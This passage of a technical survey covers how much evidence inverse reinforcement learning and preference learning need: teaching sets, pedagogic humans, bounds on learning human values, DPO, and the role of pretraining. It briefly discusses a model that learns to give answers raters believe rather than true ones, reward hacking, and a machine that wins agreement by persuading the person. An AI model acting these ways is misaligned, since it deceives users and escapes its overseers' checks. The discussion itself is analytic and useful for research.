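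*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) defines information gain for choosing an environment as well as a starting point, though its experiments vary only the starting point. It also compares demonstrations of whole rounds with expert labels for single moves. One demonstration was more informative than one label, but demonstrations averaged 8.8 moves, and that many well-chosen labels were at least as informative as one demonstration. Labels are therefore the better choice if answering that many separate questions takes the person no more effort than completing a round.

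### Choosing which environment to watch

Villin and colleagues give a guarantee for a learner that chooses environments from a fixed family, such as versions of a robot's workbench with different weights and surfaces. The learner knows how each environment works and which features make up the reward. In each of n turns, it picks an environment and watches an entropy-regularised expert give m demonstrations there.

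At first the learner goes through the environments in rotation, because it knows too little about the reward to tell which ones are informative. In the second phase it picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where it has the least. Once the first phase is over and has used no more than half of the turns, the loss in the worst environment of the family is at most of order

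d⋆d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in which the family as a whole can reveal the reward. The effective dimension d⋆ equals d_U/β when the environments are deterministic and can be larger when they are not. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. Under simple rotation, the guarantee has the number of environments in place of d_U, so with three features and 100 environments it is about 33 times weaker.

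This rate holds only up to m = βd⋆H² demonstrations per turn, which is 1,200 for three features, a 20-step task and deterministic environments. Further demonstrations in the same turn reduce random error but can't reveal anything that is hidden in that environment, so the bound stops improving until the learner picks the next environment. If one direction of the reward is hidden in every environment in the family, the learner may lose reward in a new environment where that direction matters, however many demonstrations it sees from the family.

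In simulations with 100 random mazes, a learner that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did after 100. The two-phase learner needed about 60 to catch up, but the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that skips the first phase. The learner often chose mazes where the goals were out of reach. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good.

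The benefit of choosing environments depends on how varied they are. Choosing made no difference when they all revealed the same things about the reward. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten very varied environments, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for the learner that skipped the first phase, 0.14 for the two-phase learner, 0.20 for rotation and 0.24 for IRL in a single environment.

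### The smallest teaching set

A teacher knows the goal and only has to convey it. A teaching set is a set of demonstrations from which the learner can infer a reward that makes it behave as well, or nearly as well, as the teacher. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest teaching set.

Their example is a six-cell grid much like the following district. The top row contains a customer on the left, a hill in the middle and the depot on the right. The three cells of the bottom row are flat. Entering a flat cell costs a, entering the hill costs b, and the round ends at the customer. The teacher's costs are a = 1 and b = 4, so from the depot it is better to go round through the three flat cells than over the hill. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, chooses the demonstrations as follows:

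1. It computes the teacher's best policy and the features that the courier would collect after each possible move.
2. It writes each best move as a set of constraints on the costs. Going round from the depot means that b is at least 3a. Going left from the middle of the bottom row, instead of up the hill, means that b is at least a. Heading for the customer at all means that a is at least 0.
3. It removes constraints that follow from the others. Here "b is at least a" is redundant, which leaves two.
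4. It generates a demonstration from every starting cell and notes which constraints each one reveals.
5. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most constraints not yet covered, and repeats this until it has covered them all.

A single demonstration from the depot reveals both constraints, so it is the smallest teaching set. A demonstration from the bottom right-hand cell is equally correct but less useful. A learner given only that demonstration could infer that the penalty for crossing the hill is twice that for a flat cell, and would then drive over the hill from the depot.

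On random grids of 81 cells with eight features, SCOT needed 17 single moves on average, and a learner that saw them chose a wrong action in fewer than 1% of cells. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes stopped after 5 to 8 moves, and its learner chose wrong actions in 19 to 31% of cells. Their method measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the set of rewards that still fit. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in one cell, that set becomes a flat slice with no volume, and the method stops even though many rewards remain.

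The size of the smallest teaching set is also a lower bound on the number of demonstrations an active learner needs. To be certain of acting as well as the teacher, the learner must see enough demonstrations to exclude every reward that would lead it to act worse. Those demonstrations form a teaching set, so there can't be fewer of them than in the smallest one. The learner may need more, because it doesn't know the goal and has to find out which demonstrations matter.

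SCOT only approximates this bound, because always taking the most useful demonstration next can produce a larger set than necessary. In the worst case, the set is too large by a factor of about 1 + ln k for k constraints. Brown and Niekum state a constant factor of 1 − 1/e, but that applies to a different problem, covering as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. SCOT is still a useful benchmark. In 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where its policy might be losing the most came close to SCOT, while one that asked about the states where the expert was least predictable did no better than random.

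A teaching set is also specific to the learner. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) describes two learners that share a goal but differ in what they can do. Suppose a gate leads to a place worth 2 a day, and another road leads to a place worth 1 a day. With γ = 0.9, a learner that always gets through the gate should use it, but a learner that gets through only 10% of the time should take the other road. No single set of demonstrations can teach both to act well, because a demonstration at the gate is wrong for one of them, and without one, neither learns what to do there. Lopes and Melo prove that any set of demonstrations that leaves out at least one state can lead some pair of learners to different policies.

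### Lessons in several environments

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several environments and four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of the learner's rounds, and emergency stops. Their algorithm, HSCOT, first picks environments that together can reveal every constraint, then picks the feedback to give in them.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. In a small grid, when each kind was limited to five queries, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards, since each one is a choice among many rounds. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest. Comparisons can rank two bad rounds, or two rounds with different starting points, which an expert's demonstrations never do.

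The experiments used 50 environments with the same reward, ten of them reserved for testing. With demonstrations in a simple grid, HSCOT used 4.3 environments on average, and the learner had no loss in the test environments. Teaching with the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations used 5.2 environments and left a clear loss. HSCOT's advantage therefore came from choosing better lessons, not from using more environments. The teacher knew the reward exactly and never made a mistake, so the results show what good teaching could achieve rather than how people teach.

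### How people teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) tested whether people adapt their demonstrations to a learner. In each of two online experiments, 60 people moved through a small grid. Some only had to do the task, while others had to show it to a partner and earned a bonus if the partner then did well.

In the first experiment, the goal was one of three places. The people who were showing tended to take routes that made their destination clear early. For the two goals where the choice of route could do this, they took such routes in an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for those who were just doing the task.

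In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. People doing the task went straight to the goal. Those showing it made detours over safe coloured tiles, and some went back and forth between them. The people showing the task revisited tiles 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that people were simply doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the people showing it.

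### Knowing that one is being taught

A learner can infer even more from demonstrations if it knows that a teacher chose them to be informative. Suppose the teacher in the six-cell district gives only the demonstration from the bottom right-hand cell. An ordinary learner concludes that the hill costs at least as much as a flat cell. A learner that trusts the teacher can also conclude that the hill costs less than three times as much, since otherwise the teacher would have started at the depot. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL algorithm uses this reasoning by giving more weight to rewards that would make the demonstrations both optimal and well chosen for teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with demonstrations selected by SCOT, it learned faster than a standard method.

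The inference is wrong if the person wasn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a path to infer whether it may cross the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking does so half the time, but a person who is teaching always does. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two answers, and the person stays on the path. The robot then gives a probability of one third that the grass is allowed if it assumes the person is just walking, and a probability of zero if it assumes the person is teaching.

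If the person was in fact just walking, the second robot is certain of something that is false a third of the time. If the person was teaching, the first robot is less sure than it could be, but its best guess is right. Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in general. Wrongly assuming that one is being taught never gives a better result than wrongly assuming that one isn't. The proof has two steps:

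- With a person who isn't teaching, a robot that assumes this does at least as well as any other robot.
- With that same robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't.

The second step is an assumption about people, namely that their teaching helps an ordinary learner, and the colour experiment supports it.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the data from that experiment. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worse with people who were just doing the task than the ordinary robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the ordinary robot identified the reward slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts a robot that assumes teaching more than it hurts one that doesn't. Letting the robot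 estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, instead of robots that assume good teaching.

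## What the bounds imply for human values and language models

A few thousand numbers are enough to describe a courier's goals, but they may not be enough to describe human values. Some writers have used the same theory to estimate how much evidence a machine would need to learn those values.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues as follows:

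- Premise 1: Abbeel and Ng's formula gives the number of demonstrations a learner needs if a person's values consist of k features.
- Premise 2: For 1,000 features and a horizon of about 100 steps, that number is over 20 billion, which is hopeless.
- Premise 3: For 10 features, it is about 200 times smaller.
- Conclusion: Machines can learn human values only if a small number of underlying features drive them.

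The arithmetic is right. With the essay's settings (γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. But the first premise is wrong. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough for their method, and the essay's footnote says "it suffices". This doesn't show that a learner with fewer would fail, and in their grid experiment a learner with only a few did well.

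The essay also treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. In the formula, ε is an amount of reward, and the total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the tolerance is 0.1%. A tolerance of 10% makes the numbers 10,000 times smaller.

| Formula and allowed loss | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1% of the maximum | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10% of the maximum | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
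| Syed and Schapire, 10% of the maximum | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

In Syed and Schapire's formula, the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of k. Both formulas give the same guarantee, so most of the 200-fold advantage of simple values comes from how the older bound was proved.

A valid version of the argument would need a lower bound. The closest one in the IRL literature is of order d/N, for a reward with d known features and N demonstrations. At the accuracy that took 300 demonstrations with three features, this bound gives on the order of 1,000 demonstrations for ten features and 100,000 for 1,000 features. Simpler values do take less evidence, but collecting 100,000 demonstrations is not hopeless. Listing the 1,000 features, which the bound assumes are already known, may be harder.

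The essay cites two studies of language models as evidence that preferences are low-dimensional. In one, most of the components that predicted preferences well were among the first 40 of 2,048. In the other, four components were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect of alignment training. But these models had already learned from an enormous amount of text. A reader replied that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The studies therefore suggest that a trained model needs little further information about preferences, which is a weaker claim than saying that values are simple.

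The essay also proposes a test of whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of people's answers should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. However, the same plateau would appear if values were complicated but the questions differed in only ten ways.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds for a different task, in which N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, called priors, and may have private evidence. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected values for each objective differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and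 have unlimited computing power, so real people and machines should find the task harder.

For some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. For one person and one machine with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 bits, ignoring constants. If the person had to supply them all as yes-or-no answers, it would take about 35 hours at the rate of the Atari experiments. A million objectives would take about 17 working years.

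Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead. The theorem supports the first claim only if human values consist of an enormous number of separate objectives, such as one for every state of the world. The theorem doesn't show that they do. If the objectives overlap, agreeing on some can help settle others, so the worst case may not apply.

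A second bound also depends on the number of states, D. It applies to agents that first construct a shared prior in a particular way and whose messages change the relative probability of any two states by at most a fixed factor per bit. These agents need at least on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how much their priors differ. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ states, so with ν = 0.1, two agents would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ bits to agree on a single objective.

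A machine has a much easier task if its prior beliefs are close to the person's. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with the same prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 2,000 messages.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound implying that rational agents always agree after a finite number of messages, but this needs a further condition. Suppose a person believes there is a 20% chance that a bridge is closed, a robot believes the chance is 80%, and neither has private evidence. They will never agree, because under the paper's updating rule a message changes an agent's beliefs only if it reveals private evidence.

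Even when agents agree, the machine may not have learned the person's goals. The definition treats all agents alike, so a machine that persuades the person to adopt the machine's view also satisfies the definition.

Nayebi's last lower bound concerns agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. They can need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice a difference of ν between their priors, as with the rare street corner. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large worlds. But the proof doesn't include an agent that maximises a reward, so it can't show that such an agent would exploit the difference. The bound does support Nayebi's advice to test dangerous situations deliberately, because random tests will usually miss them.

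### More values, more comparisons

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how much preference data a language model needs as the number of values grows. It analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An earlier version, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024), illustrates the problem with a dataset of personas, such as "risk-averse". Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't, and the model learns to label each statement as one it would or wouldn't make.

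The analysis follows the model through a limited number of training steps. How much each training example changes the model's answer to a new prompt depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are. The model therefore learns from statements about risk how to answer other statements about risk. With more values, each makes up a smaller share of the training data, and examples of one value can interfere with learning another if their representations overlap.

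According to *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, an online summary by Paper Notes, the number of samples per value must grow with log K for K values. We would expect this if the chance of failing on any one value falls exponentially with the number of samples for that value. To keep the total chance of failure fixed, the chance for each value must shrink in proportion to 1/K, which requires on the order of log K samples per value. Under this scaling, going from 10 values to 1,000 triples the samples per value and multiplies the total by 300.

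"Must" is too strong, though, because Im and Li prove an upper bound on the error. Like Abbeel and Ng's formula, their result shows what is enough under their assumptions, not what is necessary. They also count a comparison as correct if training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, even if the model still gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, down from 90% before training.

A dataset may also combine the values of different people. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each person's preferences as a mixture of a few prototypes estimated from everyone's data. If 1,000 people each have 1,000 weights, a learner that treats them separately has to estimate a million numbers. With ten prototypes, it has to estimate only about 20,000, made up of 1,000 weights for each prototype and ten mixture proportions for each person.

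Chen and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries, where one group preferred longer summaries and the other shorter ones. A model trained with ordinary DPO, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences, predicted 59% of answers correctly. PAL predicted 93% correctly for people in the training data and 92% for new people after ten comparisons each. This was an easy test because the learner only had to find out which of two groups each new person belonged to, which is one bit of information. Real differences between people are likely to take more.

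Diverse preferences may also affect some models less than others. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the effect depended on both model size and the amount of data.

### What pretraining contributes

Engineers pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text before they train it on demonstrations or comparisons. In Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation, the number of demonstrations grows with ln|Π|, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Pretraining makes some candidates much more plausible than others, but it doesn't remove any, since the network can still represent the same policies.

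The simple argument for deterministic policies extends to this case. Give each candidate a weight before the demonstrations, so that the weights add up to 1, and have the learner pick the candidate with the largest weight among those that fit all N demonstrations. A candidate that makes a mistake in a share p of rounds fits all of them with probability at most exp(−pN). If we allow each candidate a chance of misleading the learner equal to δ times its weight, these chances add up to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy makes a mistake in at most a share

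(ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / N

of rounds, where w is the weight of the person's own policy. If all candidates have equal weight, ln(1/w) equals ln|Π|.

The table applies this to a courier whose policy is the same at every step. The learner may make a mistake in 5% of rounds, with 99% confidence.

| Weight of the courier's policy before the demonstrations | Demonstrations that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4^100 (no prior knowledge) | 2,900 |
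| 1 in a million | 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 230 |
| 1 in 4^200 (misleading prior knowledge) | 5,600 |

Engineers don't train real language models by this rule, so the calculation only illustrates why pretraining can so greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Offline Imitation Learning upon Arbitrary Demonstrations by Pre-Training Dynamics Representations* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to imitation learning. Its learner first learns how the environment responds to actions, which leaves fewer parameters to learn from the expert.

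Pretraining is still subject to the lower bounds on information, but it can supply many of the bits that would otherwise have to come from demonstrations or comparisons. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at up to 17 bits each, holds up to about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, whereas a million comparisons provide at most a million bits. Most of the information in the text is unrelated to anyone's goals, but even a tiny share of it could exceed what people could provide by answering questions.

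Doing well on familiar prompts after little training doesn't show that a model has identified the goal. Suppose one possible goal is to give true answers and another is to give answers that raters believe are true. The two conflict only when the raters are wrong, which might happen on one prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 familiar prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case a model with either goal gets the same score. More comparisons from the same raters make the problem worse, because the raters favour the wrong goal whenever the two conflict.

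The guarantees don't cover a new use in which raters are often wrong, such as answering research questions when nobody can check the answers. If the training data don't distinguish the two goals, the model's behaviour in that use depends on which goal pretraining made more plausible.

### Giving more than one answer

A language model can sometimes give several answers and let the user keep the best one. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that this can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Their learner is given prompts with one response each, from a demonstrator who may be far from optimal. It is also given N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct, but it never observes a reward. Its score is the reward of the best of its k answers, and that score must come within ε of the demonstrator's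 average reward.

With one answer, the learner needs on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. With two or more, it needs only on the order of

(1/ε) (log N / log k + log(1/δ)).

The canal-street example shows how a learner can need fewer observations when it may suggest more than one option. If the courier takes the right street only 52.5% of the time, a learner that must pick one street needs about 2,200 observations, but one that may suggest both needs none.

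For a million candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 7,000 demonstrations are enough if the learner can give two answers, and about 2,800 if it can give ten. With one answer, the number is on the order of 170,000, ignoring constants. If the demonstrator is optimal, a learner with one answer also needs a number of demonstrations proportional only to 1/ε, so allowing more than one answer saves the most when demonstrations are poor. The additional saving from increasing the number of answers, k, can disappear if the same policy must do well under every candidate reward at once.

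This works well when someone can easily tell which answer is best, for example by running a program to see if it works. The learner that suggests both streets still hasn't identified the right one, so the user has to. An agent that can act only once, such as one that books a single tram ticket, can't use the method.

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues) found that when people could label only a limited amount of training data, it was better to collect more responses to fewer prompts than to cover many prompts.

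### Whether data is the bottleneck

Ma and colleagues call limited data "a major bottleneck" for imitation from fixed records. *Data for IRL*, an essay on learning human values, gives reasons to expect the same problem in learning values. People apply their values differently in different contexts, so data from social media may not show much about how they act elsewhere. Values also change over time, and few people today would want an AI with the values of 1522. But people share many values. Nearly everyone objects to causing needless harm, so a learner doesn't have to relearn this for each person.

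The main obstacle may be getting reliable answers about plans whose consequences people can't judge, rather than data efficiency. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with only about 900 comparisons, and today's language models start with far more knowledge. If comparisons are already efficient enough, there is less reason to infer goals from indirect evidence such as demonstrations. Indirect evidence may save people's time, but it can lead to worse conclusions about what they want.

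A commenter on *Data for IRL* similarly thinks that people's imperfect planning and limited knowledge could make IRL unsuitable for alignment, and expects comparisons to work better. The commenter doesn't see context as a crucial obstacle.

Whether scarce data or systematic error is the bigger problem depends on whose goals the machine has to learn. An assistant that adapts to one customer may get only ten or twenty answers, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each. A company that trains a general model can pay for many thousands of comparisons, but collecting more won't correct a mistake that all its raters make.
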